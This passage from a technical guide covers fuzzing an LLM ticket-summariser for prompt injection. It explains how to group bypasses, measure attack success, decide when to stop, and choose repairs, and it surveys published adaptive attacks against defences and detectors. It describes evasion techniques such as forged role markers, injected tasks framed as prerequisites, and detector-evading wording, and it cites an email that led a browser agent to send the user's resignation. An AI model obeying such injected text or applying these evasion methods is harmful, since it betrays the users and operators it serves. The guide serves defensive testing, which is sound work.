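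Their analysis excludes attackers who can easily and directly check every attempt, as many prompt-injection attackers can. For example, an attacker who wants an agent to send an email only has to look in the inbox, and a misleading reply won't put a message there. Fake replies would also be a poor fit for the summariser, because a filter that wrongly flagged an honest ticket would give the staff member a false summary, which is the kind of harm the protections are supposed to prevent.

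Vague error messages are most useful when combined with a limit on attempts. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who can send 100 tickets an hour will probably succeed within the hour, while one limited to five a day has about an even chance after a week. A limit per account works only if new accounts are hard to get, and it doesn't stop an input that already works reliably.

If a filter wrongly blocks an honest customer's ticket, the customer can't tell from a vague message what to change. The help desk can reduce this problem by putting a reference number in the message, so that staff can find the detailed log entry without revealing the filter's decision to the customer.

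## Grouping test cases by behaviour

A campaign against the ticket summariser might end with 300 confirmed bypasses. The developers need to know how many weaknesses those tickets exploit, because the weaknesses are what they will repair. The number is probably much smaller than 300. *GPTrace* (Herter, 2025) tested a way to remove duplicates from ordinary fuzzing results, using data containing over 300,000 crashing inputs but only 50 known bugs.

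### Why a campaign repeats itself

Many different inputs can often trigger the same bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives the example of a buffer overrun, which almost any sufficiently long input will trigger. One fuzzer can therefore report more crashes than another and still find fewer bugs.

The way prompt fuzzers search also creates duplicates. Selection rules such as UCB1 favour seeds that have done well, so the pool fills with descendants of a few successful seeds. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Trained generators also come to produce less varied attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), training the defending model alongside the attacker delayed this loss of variety, but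 the different versions of the experiment had converged by iteration 24. A companion paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), therefore recommends tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

Human attackers also repeat themselves. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one participant produced all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successful attacks. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so counting each one as a separate discovery would have greatly exaggerated the number of weaknesses.

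### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Exact copies of a prompt are easy to find, but rewordings are harder. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on public web pages, found that comparing words wasn't enough, because prompts with the same intent could be worded very differently. The researchers grouped the prompts by meaning and labelled each group by hand.

Near-identical tickets can also work for different reasons. Suppose two tickets differ only in the few characters before the injected request. In one, those characters imitate a role marker, and the model treats the request as the developer's. In the other, they form an ordinary heading, and the model treats the request as part of the summary. Escaping may stop only the first ticket, although a text comparison would group them as duplicates.

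Software fuzzers have a related problem when they use code coverage to group crashes. *FuzzerAid* (2022) shows a small program in which two paths lead to the same faulty line. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, would count crashes from the two paths as separate bugs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes another common method, which groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. This method can fail because some crashes happen far from the code that caused them.

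### What goes into a behaviour profile

A behaviour profile records what happened when the tester ran one input several times against each template variant. Two inputs with similar profiles, even if worded differently, get past the same protections and fail against the same ones.

| Field | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome on each variant | Number of successes and runs | Which protections stop the ticket |
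| Type of failure | Refusal, partial compliance or ordinary summary | Whether the model objected to the request or ignored it |
| Filter decision | Passed, blocked or not run, with any category | Whether the ticket resembles a known attack |
| Tool calls in order | Names and arguments | How far an injected task got in an agent |
| Necessary part | What remains after removing everything that isn't needed | Which words or characters cause the effect |

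Outcomes are the easiest field to compare, so a tester can group test cases by outcome first and then use the other fields to split groups that look mixed. For example, two tickets may both fail against V4, the variant that repeats the task instruction, but one gets a refusal and the other an ordinary summary.

Failed tickets also have profiles. IterInject uses a very simple form of them when it chooses its next seed based on the most common failure label in a batch.

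### Three tickets and five variants

Suppose repeated runs give these results for three tickets.

| Ticket | V1: no protection | V2: delimiters | V3: escaping | V4: repeated instruction | V5: input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| B | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| C | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

A and B both fail when the application escapes the ticket, so they probably depend on role markers or other characters that escaping changes. B also gets past the filter. C doesn't need those characters, but either delimiters or a repeated instruction will stop it. This is consistent with C being a request in ordinary language.

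The Jaccard index, which TEFuzz applies to lines of code, can also compare the variants that two tickets defeat. Between them, A and B defeat four variants and share three of these (V1, V2 and V4), so their similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. A and C share only V1 out of four, which gives 0.25, and B and C share only V1 out of five, or 0.20.

The tester then chooses a threshold and groups tickets whose similarity reaches it. The grouping also depends on whether a ticket must match all of a group's members or only one to join.

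| Threshold | Groups if one match is enough | Groups if every pair must match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A; B; C | A; B; C |
| 0.50 | A and B; C | A and B; C |
| 0.25 | A, B and C | A and B; C |
| 0.20 | A, B and C | A, B and C |

At 0.25, C can join the group through its match with A, even though C and B are not similar enough to match. In a large campaign, a chain of such matches can connect tickets that have almost nothing in common. Requiring every pair in a group to match prevents this.

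TEFuzz's threshold of 0.95 would be too strict here. With five variants, two different profiles can have a similarity of at most 4/5, so any threshold above 0.80 groups only identical profiles. A threshold of 0.50 gives the most sensible result in this example but may not suit other campaigns.

The grouping also depends on the similarity measure. Every ticket defeats V1, so V1 adds to every similarity without helping to distinguish the tickets. The Jaccard index also ignores shared failures, although A and B's shared failure against V3 is the best clue to their cause. The table compares three similarity measures.

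| Pair | Jaccard, all variants | Jaccard without V1 | Share of variants with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Counting shared failures works well with five variants that each stop different tickets. If most variants stopped nearly every ticket, the count would make unrelated tickets look alike, and the Jaccard index would be better.

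### When outcomes change between runs

Suppose A's true success rate is 60% against V1, V2 and V4, and zero against V3 and V5. With one run per variant, the tester would record A's correct profile 22% of the time (0.6³). Two profiles of A made this way would match 14% of the time, so a program that groups test cases by profile could file A under two different tickets.

Repeated runs solve most of this problem. Suppose the tester runs each ticket 20 times per variant and counts a variant as defeated after at least five successes. A ticket with a true success rate of 60% would miss that cut-off about once in 3,000 attempts, and one with a true rate of 5% would reach it about once in 400. But a ticket with a true rate of 25% would reach it 59% of the time, so its profile would still be unreliable.

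Using the success rates themselves avoids a sharp cut-off. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two tickets' success rates against variant i, a version of the Jaccard index for rates is

J = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Suppose A succeeds in 60%, 55%, 0%, 50% and 5% of runs against V1 to V5, and B in 65%, 50%, 5%, 45% and 40%. The smaller rates in each pair add up to 160 and the larger ones to 215, so the similarity is 0.74, almost the same as before. However, a ticket with the same pattern as A but half the success rates would have a similarity to A of only 0.5. Dividing each ticket's rates by its highest rate corrects this, but magnifies chance differences between tickets that rarely work.

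Profiling 300 tickets at 100 calls each takes 30,000 calls. The tester can reduce this number by combining the runs of exact copies. Profiling only one ticket from each set of near-copies reduces it further, but may hide an important difference of a few characters, so it is worth profiling a second ticket from each large set.

### Profiles, embeddings and labels

Text embeddings and labels assigned by a model can be used to group test cases without further calls to the target. They describe the attack text rather than its effect, which a behaviour profile records.

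In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give the most useful measurements of embeddings. They collected 4,663 injection templates from public datasets and removed the attacker's request from each. They then grouped the embeddings into 33 clusters and compared the clusters with labels for how each injection was constructed. Their main measure, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

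| Way of grouping | Agreement with the construction labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.36 |
| Source dataset | 0.40 |
| Embeddings from the same model, instructed to represent construction | 0.51 |

Ordinary embeddings did slightly worse than sorting the templates by where they came from. The instruction helped, but source still strongly influenced the clusters. Of the pairs with the same techniques, 98% shared a cluster when both templates came from one dataset, but only 0.3% did when they came from different datasets, compared with 15% of random pairs. If a campaign starts with seeds from a public game and from an organisation's own red team, embeddings may therefore sort the resulting tickets by origin even when the tickets exploit the same weakness.

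The clustering algorithm matters as well. One that could leave out templates it found hard to place left out 70% of the ordinary embeddings.

A model can identify the techniques in a text quite reliably. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to assign six broad classes and a larger set of techniques, and to cite the words that supported each label. They checked a sample of 300 against one author's labels. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Because only one person labelled the sample, the study can't show how often people would disagree.

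Even accurate labels may not identify why an attempt succeeded. The typical template in that study combined three techniques, and 99% of the templates belonged to the same broad class. Dziemian and colleagues used models and manual checks to reduce more than 150,000 strategy descriptions to 27 strategies, and each attempt used four of them on average. If a ticket contains a forged role marker and a claim of urgency, labels can record both, but not which one the model responded to.

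| Method | Extra calls to the target | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour profile | 100 per ticket in this example | Shows which protections stop a ticket | Different causes can produce the same profile |
| Text embedding | None | Finds near-copies cheaply | Topic and source affect the groups |
| Model's labels | None | Gives groups readable names | Doesn't show which technique worked |

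Five variants allow only 31 profiles with at least one success, so a large campaign will group some unrelated tickets together. Adding a variant designed to separate two suspected causes can help.

Another option is to embed the record of what happened. Herter's tool embeds data from software crashes, and it removed duplicates noticeably better than hand-written comparisons of the functions called before each crash. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* embedded the records of successful attacks on agents and found smaller clusters that matched particular strategies. The summariser's records are mostly short summaries, so they probably contain too little information for this.

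A literature search found no tests of clustering by behaviour on prompt templates, so the case for profiles rests on reasoning and experience with software fuzzers. A sensible compromise is to use embeddings to find near-copies, profiles to form the groups and a model's labels to describe them.

### Choosing and shortening a representative

Each group needs one representative ticket that developers can study and rerun. It should succeed often and defeat as many variants as possible. B is a better choice than A because it also shows that the filter can fail. The tester should measure the chosen ticket's success rate again with fresh runs. The other tickets in the group are still useful for testing repairs.

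A ticket from a long search often contains sentences that do nothing. To remove them:

1. Divide the ticket into parts, such as sentences, headings and groups of special characters.
2. Remove one part and run the shorter ticket ten times against a variant that the original defeats.
3. If it still succeeds at least three times, leave that part out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat until removing any single remaining part stops the ticket from working.
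5. Run the final version against all five variants and compare its profile with the original's.

If the ticket works 60% of the time, removing a part that doesn't affect its success rate passes this test 99% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. A removal that lowers the success rate to 5% passes only about 1% of the time. Trying to remove each part of an eight-part ticket takes 80 runs. Trying to remove half the ticket first can avoid many of these runs.

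In the second step, the tester should shorten B against V5, then check it against the other variants. Shortening it against V1 may remove the wording that gets it past V5's filter, leaving a ticket that behaves like A. As with repaired tickets, the forbidden instruction and both parts of the marker have to stay.

The final ticket may not be the shortest possible one. If a ticket contains two separate tricks and either is enough, the procedure removes whichever it tries to remove first and keeps the other. Since most injections combine several techniques, this could happen often. Repeating the procedure in a different order may reveal the removed trick, which developers would otherwise discover only after blocking the one it kept.

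### Testing a group with one repair

If the test cases in a group share a cause, one narrow change to the template should stop them all. To check this, the tester makes that change, reruns every test case in the group, and splits the group if some injections still succeed.

A group must be tested with a repair that wasn't used to form it. A and B were grouped partly because both fail against V3, so showing again that escaping stops them would prove nothing. A better test is to delete copied role markers from tickets before insertion and leave all other characters unchanged. If A and B then fail while C still succeeds, role markers are probably what A and B have in common. If A fails but B still succeeds, B must rely on something other than role markers.

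A change to the template can stop a bypass without addressing its cause. For example, a filter that blocked every ticket would make all 300 bypasses look like one group. The tester should check that ordinary tickets still get good summaries and that tickets from other groups still bypass the template. The tester should also try rewording the template without adding any protection, because even harmless changes can affect a model's behaviour. If that stops A and B too, they may just be sensitive to small changes in wording.

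If a ticket that used to work 60% of the time fails 20 times in a row after a repair, that is strong evidence that the repair affected it. At 95% confidence, the ticket's true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Searches that keep different kinds of input

A fuzzer can also look for variety during the search, instead of removing duplicates afterwards. Many such methods build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible solutions into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to prompts that elicit unsafe answers, using a grid of 100 cells that crossed ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack.

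1. Choose a stored prompt at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Ask a model to rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then its attack style.
3. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original prompt.
4. Send it to the target, and let a judge model compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
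5. Keep whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are now out of date. The search did worse when it ignored stored prompts or changed prompts only within their own cells, so adapting a successful prompt to a different cell seems to help.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that keeping only one prompt per grid cell limits diversity. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a preset grid.

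*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) groups prompts by six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges, which gives 216 cells. The search filled only 36 of them. There are also 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, so perhaps the prompts within each combination were about the same length and the length categories added nothing. The paper doesn't test this.

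A filled cell in Mitra's grid may contain a failed attack, because the algorithm stores the first prompt that fits an empty cell whether or not it works. None of the prompts stored for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, worked. A judge based on refusal phrases rated all of that model's answers as ambiguous, so its ratings couldn't guide the search. That judge was wrong about 12% of the time in a manual check of 50 answers.

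These grids all describe the text of a prompt, so a hundred prompts in different styles could still exploit one weakness. Someone testing a template could instead use the behaviour profile as the cell and keep the best ticket for each pattern of defeated variants. This suits the original MAP-Elites, which works out a solution's cell after creating it. Rainbow Teaming's first step would have to change, because it chooses the cell in advance and a ticket's profile is unknown until the ticket is run.

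The full 100 calls per ticket would be too many during such a search. Three runs per variant would take 15 calls and give a rough profile, but a lucky run could put a weak ticket in a rare cell, where it would stay unless the search found a better one. The fuzzer should rerun stored tickets from time to time and move any whose profile changes. If many cells still contain a ticket that the search found only once, the search has probably missed other kinds of bypass.

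## Judging the results and repairing the template

Once a tester has sorted the bypasses into groups, the developers need to know how serious the result is and what to change. The same campaign can produce a high or low success rate, depending on what the tester counts.

### Four measures

| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-input rate | Share of protections that the most successful input defeats | How far could one copied ticket get? |
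| Top-few rate | Share that at least one of the few best inputs defeats | What could an attacker do in a handful of tries? |
| Coverage | Share that at least one input in the whole campaign defeats | Which protections can fail at all? |
| Queries to first bypass | Calls to the target before the first confirmed success | How hard is a bypass to find? |

Yu and colleagues report the first three measures for PromptFuzz, using five inputs for the second. Tickets A, B and C from the grouping example show how these measures can differ. A defeats three of the five variants, B defeats the same three and V5, and C defeats V1 and V3. The best single-input rate is 80%, from B. The two best tickets together also reach only 80%, because B defeats every variant that A does. Coverage is 100% because C, despite having the lowest rate, is the only ticket that gets past the escaping in V3.

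Coverage can only rise as a campaign continues, so it is hard to interpret without the number of queries used. The tester should count a variant as defeated only after fresh runs confirm the bypass.

As with PromptFuzz, the best single-input rate is too high if the same runs are used to choose the input and score it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduce this bias in Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In these tests, an attacker hides text in an email or calendar event to make the model send out private data, such as the user's passport number. The search optimises each text on one set of invented conversations, and the researchers then test it on 500 others. They report the highest rate that any text from an attack reaches on those 500, so they still use the same conversations to choose the best text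 and score it. In the tests without defences, each attack produced fewer than 20 texts, which limits the remaining bias.

Some campaigns never find a bypass, so the tester can't calculate an average number of queries to the first one. If four campaigns need 400, 900, 1,300 and 2,600 queries and a fifth finds nothing in 5,000, the tester can still report a median of 1,300 and one campaign without a bypass. Shi and colleagues instead count the queries needed to find the best input, which measures the cost of an attack that works on many users. Finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

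### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two campaigns are comparable only if both had the same number of queries to the target. That number should include the queries used in preparation, which came to 20,000 for each goal in PromptFuzz.

Results also vary by chance between identical campaigns. When Yu and colleagues ran PromptFuzz five times, its best single-input rate had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. With that much variation, if two fuzzers are each run five times, their averages must differ by about five points or more for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

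A fixed list of known injections provides a baseline for measuring how much the search adds. The list should get the same query budget as the search. For example, to match a search that used 5,000 queries, the tester can run each of 100 listed tickets 50 times.

### What a clean campaign shows

Suppose a ticket never produces the marker in 300 independent runs. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. After n failures and no successes, the bound is

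1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large n.

This bound covers one ticket against one version of the target. If the tester ran 300 different tickets once each, the bound would apply to their average success rate. A low average can still include a ticket that works half the time, and that ticket has a 50% chance of failing its only run. Neither bound covers tickets the campaign never tried.

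*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a similar limit for ordinary fuzzing. An estimate of the remaining risk holds only if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester.

A good result on old inputs can be misleading. In tests by Shi and colleagues, 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. A new search against Gemini 2.5 then found a text that succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. The 1,799 prompts covered a wider range of tools and data than that scenario, so adapting the attack may not explain the whole difference between 18% and 94.6%. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new search.

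### When to stop searching

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to a survey of species in a rain forest. If an ecologist has caught many species only once, there are probably many more that nobody has caught yet. The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. For a fuzzing campaign, it is

chance that the next bypass is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of bypasses and f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one member. If 12 of 200 bypasses are the only members of their groups, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%. If those 200 bypasses came from 10,000 test cases, the chance that the next test case reveals a new kind is only 0.12%. A tester can decide in advance to stop when this figure falls below a chosen level. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter, also uses Good-Turing for campaigns that find no vulnerability at all.

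The formula assumes that each bypass is an independent draw, but a feedback-guided fuzzer chooses inputs based on earlier results. Suppose it uses one of the 12 single tickets as a seed, and ten of the mutants succeed in the same way. Then f₁ is 11 and n is 210, so the estimate drops to 5.2%, even though the ten successes provide no information about the kinds of bypass it hasn't found.

Studies of software fuzzers differ on how much this matters. Böhme tested the estimate on six programs with AFL, an adaptive fuzzer, and found it reasonably accurate. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators meant for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

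Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the opposite error, an overestimate, when Good-Turing counts newly reached parts of a program's code. It would have kept a tester working seven times as long as their method would. The error arises because a single input can reach many connected pieces of code, which the usual estimate treats as unrelated. Each ticket belongs to only one group, so this problem shouldn't arise here, and an underestimate is the greater danger.

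Treating each campaign as one draw avoids most of the problem, because one campaign's results don't affect the next. Suppose five campaigns find 14 groups between them, and four of those groups appear in only one campaign. The next campaign should find about 4/5 = 0.8 new groups on average, so it is probably worth running. However, campaigns with the same seeds and mutators are likely to miss the same groups. If a sixth campaign with the same setup finds nothing new, the tester should try a different generator before stopping.

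### Promptfoo's objection

In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, an undated post on the website of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing LLM applications, Sauter argues that fuzzing these applications is "rarely successful". She mostly uses "fuzzing" to mean sending a fixed list of attack texts, which works well for SQL injection. An LLM application has its own task and rules, so it may reject all 10,000 texts on a list if they have nothing to do with that task. Her example is a chatbot that helps people find hotels, where an attack is more likely to work inside a plausible request for a room in Miami.

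Sauter recommends generating inputs for each application and using Promptfoo's own product to do it. The post reports no experiment, and Promptfoo gains if readers choose its product over the fuzzing tools she lists.

Her criticism of fixed lists is partly right. The Gemini results show that a fixed set can badly underestimate the risk, but in the PromptFuzz experiments, a fixed set of 80 seeds together bypassed about three-quarters of the protections against the 2024 model.

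The objection doesn't apply to a fuzzer that adapts its inputs to results. PromptFuzz started with those 80 seeds and more than tripled the best single-input rate for extraction. Sauter's advice to fit the input to the application's task is also good advice for writing seeds, so the disagreement is largely about what "fuzzing" covers.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

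The 12 include defences against jailbreaks. The table covers some of those against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
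| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the automated attacks in this table came from a search that uses a model to suggest mutations and keeps the best inputs, much like the loop in PromptFuzz. The successful inputs suggest why the defences failed. Against Prompt Sandwiching, an input could present the injected task as something the agent had to finish before the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help. Many inputs that got past the detectors resembled ordinary office rules, so a classifier can't block them without also blocking legitimate text.

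These figures are for a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and they gave the search each detector's confidence score, which the help desk's customer would never see. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the benchmarks differed. At least seven of the researchers also worked on the Gemini tests, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

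More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. In a selected set of scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This shows that people can find bypasses that an automated campaign misses, but not that a typical person does better than the search, because a crowd of that size has a large advantage over a single search. Nasr and colleagues think the strongest evidence testing can provide for a defence is that people tried hard to break it and failed.

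### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Use in the summariser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Add a warning or a more specific instruction after the ticket | An attacker can write a request that fits the new wording |
| Escaping | Encode the characters used in role markers | Instructions in ordinary sentences pass through |
| Filter | Block tickets that resemble injections | Misses unfamiliar wording and blocks some honest tickets |
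| Separate channels | Send the ticket in its own message | The model still reads everything as one sequence |
| Training | Fine-tune the model on the bypasses found | A new search can find others |
| Limits on tools and output | Remove whatever the task doesn't need | A summary can still contain false statements |

The behaviour profile suggests which repair to try first. Escaping takes little effort, so it is a good first choice for tickets like A and B, which seem to depend on role markers. A ticket written in ordinary sentences needs a different repair.

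Rewording the template can work well if the new instruction is in the right place. Shi and colleagues found that explaining prompt injection, with examples, before the retrieved text helped only slightly. Adding a warning after the text not to reveal private information helped much more. In one scenario on Gemini 2.0, this warning reduced the success rate of TAP, the strongest adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5, from 100% to 10.8%.

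Prompt Sandwiching also puts an instruction after the outside text, yet it failed more than 95% of the time. The warning may have done better because it forbids the exact harm the attacker wants, while a repeated request only restates the task. The models and attacks also differed, so this explanation is uncertain. The warning can also stop a user from deliberately sharing data with someone they trust, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against multi-step attacks. A similar rule in the summariser might forbid codes in the summary, but then staff would lose real order numbers.

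**Separate channels** are worth adding to the summariser because its template currently goes to the model as one user message. But sending the ticket separately won't make it as safe as a query parameter. The StruQ defence trains a model to expect instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that could write only in the data part, and it beat StruQ in every case they tested.

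### Filters and the inputs they meet

Yu and colleagues tested two commercial prompt-injection detectors with the 20 inputs that were most successful against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 20 most successful against a version they had fine-tuned to resist injection. The table shows how many got past each detector.

| Model that the inputs were optimised against | Extraction: vendor 1 | Extraction: vendor 2 | Hijacking: vendor 1 | Hijacking: vendor 2 |
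|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 90% | 40% | 70% | 45% |

A tester who saw only the first row would have rated both services highly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model forced the search to find less obvious wording, which the detectors then missed. They didn't test this explanation. Each percentage comes from only 20 inputs, but most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. Testing a filter and a model separately can therefore mislead a tester about how they work together. After changing either one, the tester should search again with both in place.

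A filter can also be attacked. One of the inputs got past the first vendor's detector and made the language model behind it print the attacker's phrase.

Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't stop their attacks either. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a filter like V5's is easy to add. The developers should measure how many ordinary tickets it blocks. If it wrongly blocks 1% of tickets and the help desk receives 500 a day, it will reject about five honest customers' tickets a day.

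### Training on the inputs found

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,940 examples, including injections and ordinary tasks, and then ran PromptFuzz against it again. The best original seed now defeated fewer than 5% of the protections, but PromptFuzz still found an input that defeated more than 10%, and its inputs together defeated more than 40%. Before fine-tuning, this combined coverage had been above 90% for both goals, so the training helped considerably. The researchers ran this test only once because fine-tuned models cost more to query, and the model dates from 2024.

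Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way on a much larger scale. The team generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a safe answer. They got these answers by running the model with the warning described above and keeping the responses in which the attack failed. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, to test whether the model would also learn to resist calendar attacks.

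| Adaptive attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: a model rewrites the text | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic: one model writes and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search: adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the difference in percentage points. Training almost eliminated attacks that rely on random tokens, including those on the calendar tool. It did much less against attacks in natural language, and TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario hardly changed.

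Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning, TAP had succeeded only 10.8% of the time on the older model, so most of the protection in this scenario came from one instruction in the prompt. These results are for the Flash models without the other safeguards in Google's products.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuous version of this process. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages and act on them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that sends a draft injection to a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, and revises the draft several times before its final attempt. In one attack the model found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing an out-of-office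 reply.

When the attacker finds a new kind of injection, OpenAI trains the agent against it. The company also uses the attack records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The post gives no success rates from before or after these changes, so readers can't tell how much they help. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

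Few teams could afford such a programme for a ticket summariser, and many applications use a hosted model that their developers can't retrain. These teams can still apply the same cycle of searching, repairing and searching again to the template and its filters.

### Limits on tools and output

Developers can restrict what a model can do after an injection succeeds, instead of making injections less likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues, who built IterInject, tested AgentDojo's optional defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of these defences, a tool filter, isolates the agent's tool calls from untrusted text.

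| Defence | Hand-written prompts | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| Delimiters | 15.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Repeated instruction | 12.7% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Injection detector | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Tool filter | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The tool filter cut every attack method to about two successes in 510 cases. Delimiters and repeated instructions appear to do fairly well in this test, but the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues beat both types of defence more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe their test as a check on whether optimised inputs still work with a defence switched on, which is easier for a defence to withstand than a new search aimed at it.

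A tool filter should hold up better under a new search, because no wording can make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. But the filter can't stop an attack that misuses a tool the user's task needs, such as one that makes an agent refund the wrong amount. The table covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the filter blocked.

The summariser has no tools to remove, but its developers can still limit the harm a bypass could do by keeping real secrets out of the template and displaying summaries as plain text, so that a URL from a ticket can't load an image. Neither change would stop the model from printing the marker, so the measured success rate would stay the same.

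The oracle can also miss leaks after a repair. If the developers add an output filter that deletes the exact canary, the oracle will stop reporting leaks, but the model could still reveal a real secret in other words or with spaces between the letters. A repair shouldn't depend on the test's own strings, and the tester can check this by changing the canary and marker before the next campaign.

### Regression testing

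The tester should repeat a stored set of tests after any change to the template, filters, framework or model. The set should include:

1. the rendering check for every slot;
2. the fixed list of known injections;
3. the representative ticket from each group, with a few other members;
4. ordinary tickets, to check that the summaries are still good and that the filter lets them through.

Each old bypass needs enough runs to reveal whether it has started working again. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a ticket with success rate r, the tester needs

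n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

runs. That is 29 runs for a rate of 10% and 59 for a rate of 5%. With 15 groups and three tickets from each, 29 runs per ticket come to 1,305 calls. A split marker rarely appears by accident, so even one success is a good reason to run that ticket again.

A new model needs the same tests even if it scores higher on general benchmarks. Google has run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues found that robustness didn't improve along with general ability. Some models became easier to attack as they got better at following instructions.

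If the stored tests pass, the tester should still run a short new search, because a repair may stop only the inputs that the developers already know about. The new search can't replace the stored tests, though. Shi and colleagues compared three attacks against eight defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimised against the defence did at least as well as those optimised without it, but in the other eight they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making the model any safer.

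The tester should add every newly confirmed bypass to the stored set, which also needs the positive control. If a new model can't join the two parts of the marker, every stored ticket will appear to fail, and without the control the tester could mistake this for a successful repair.
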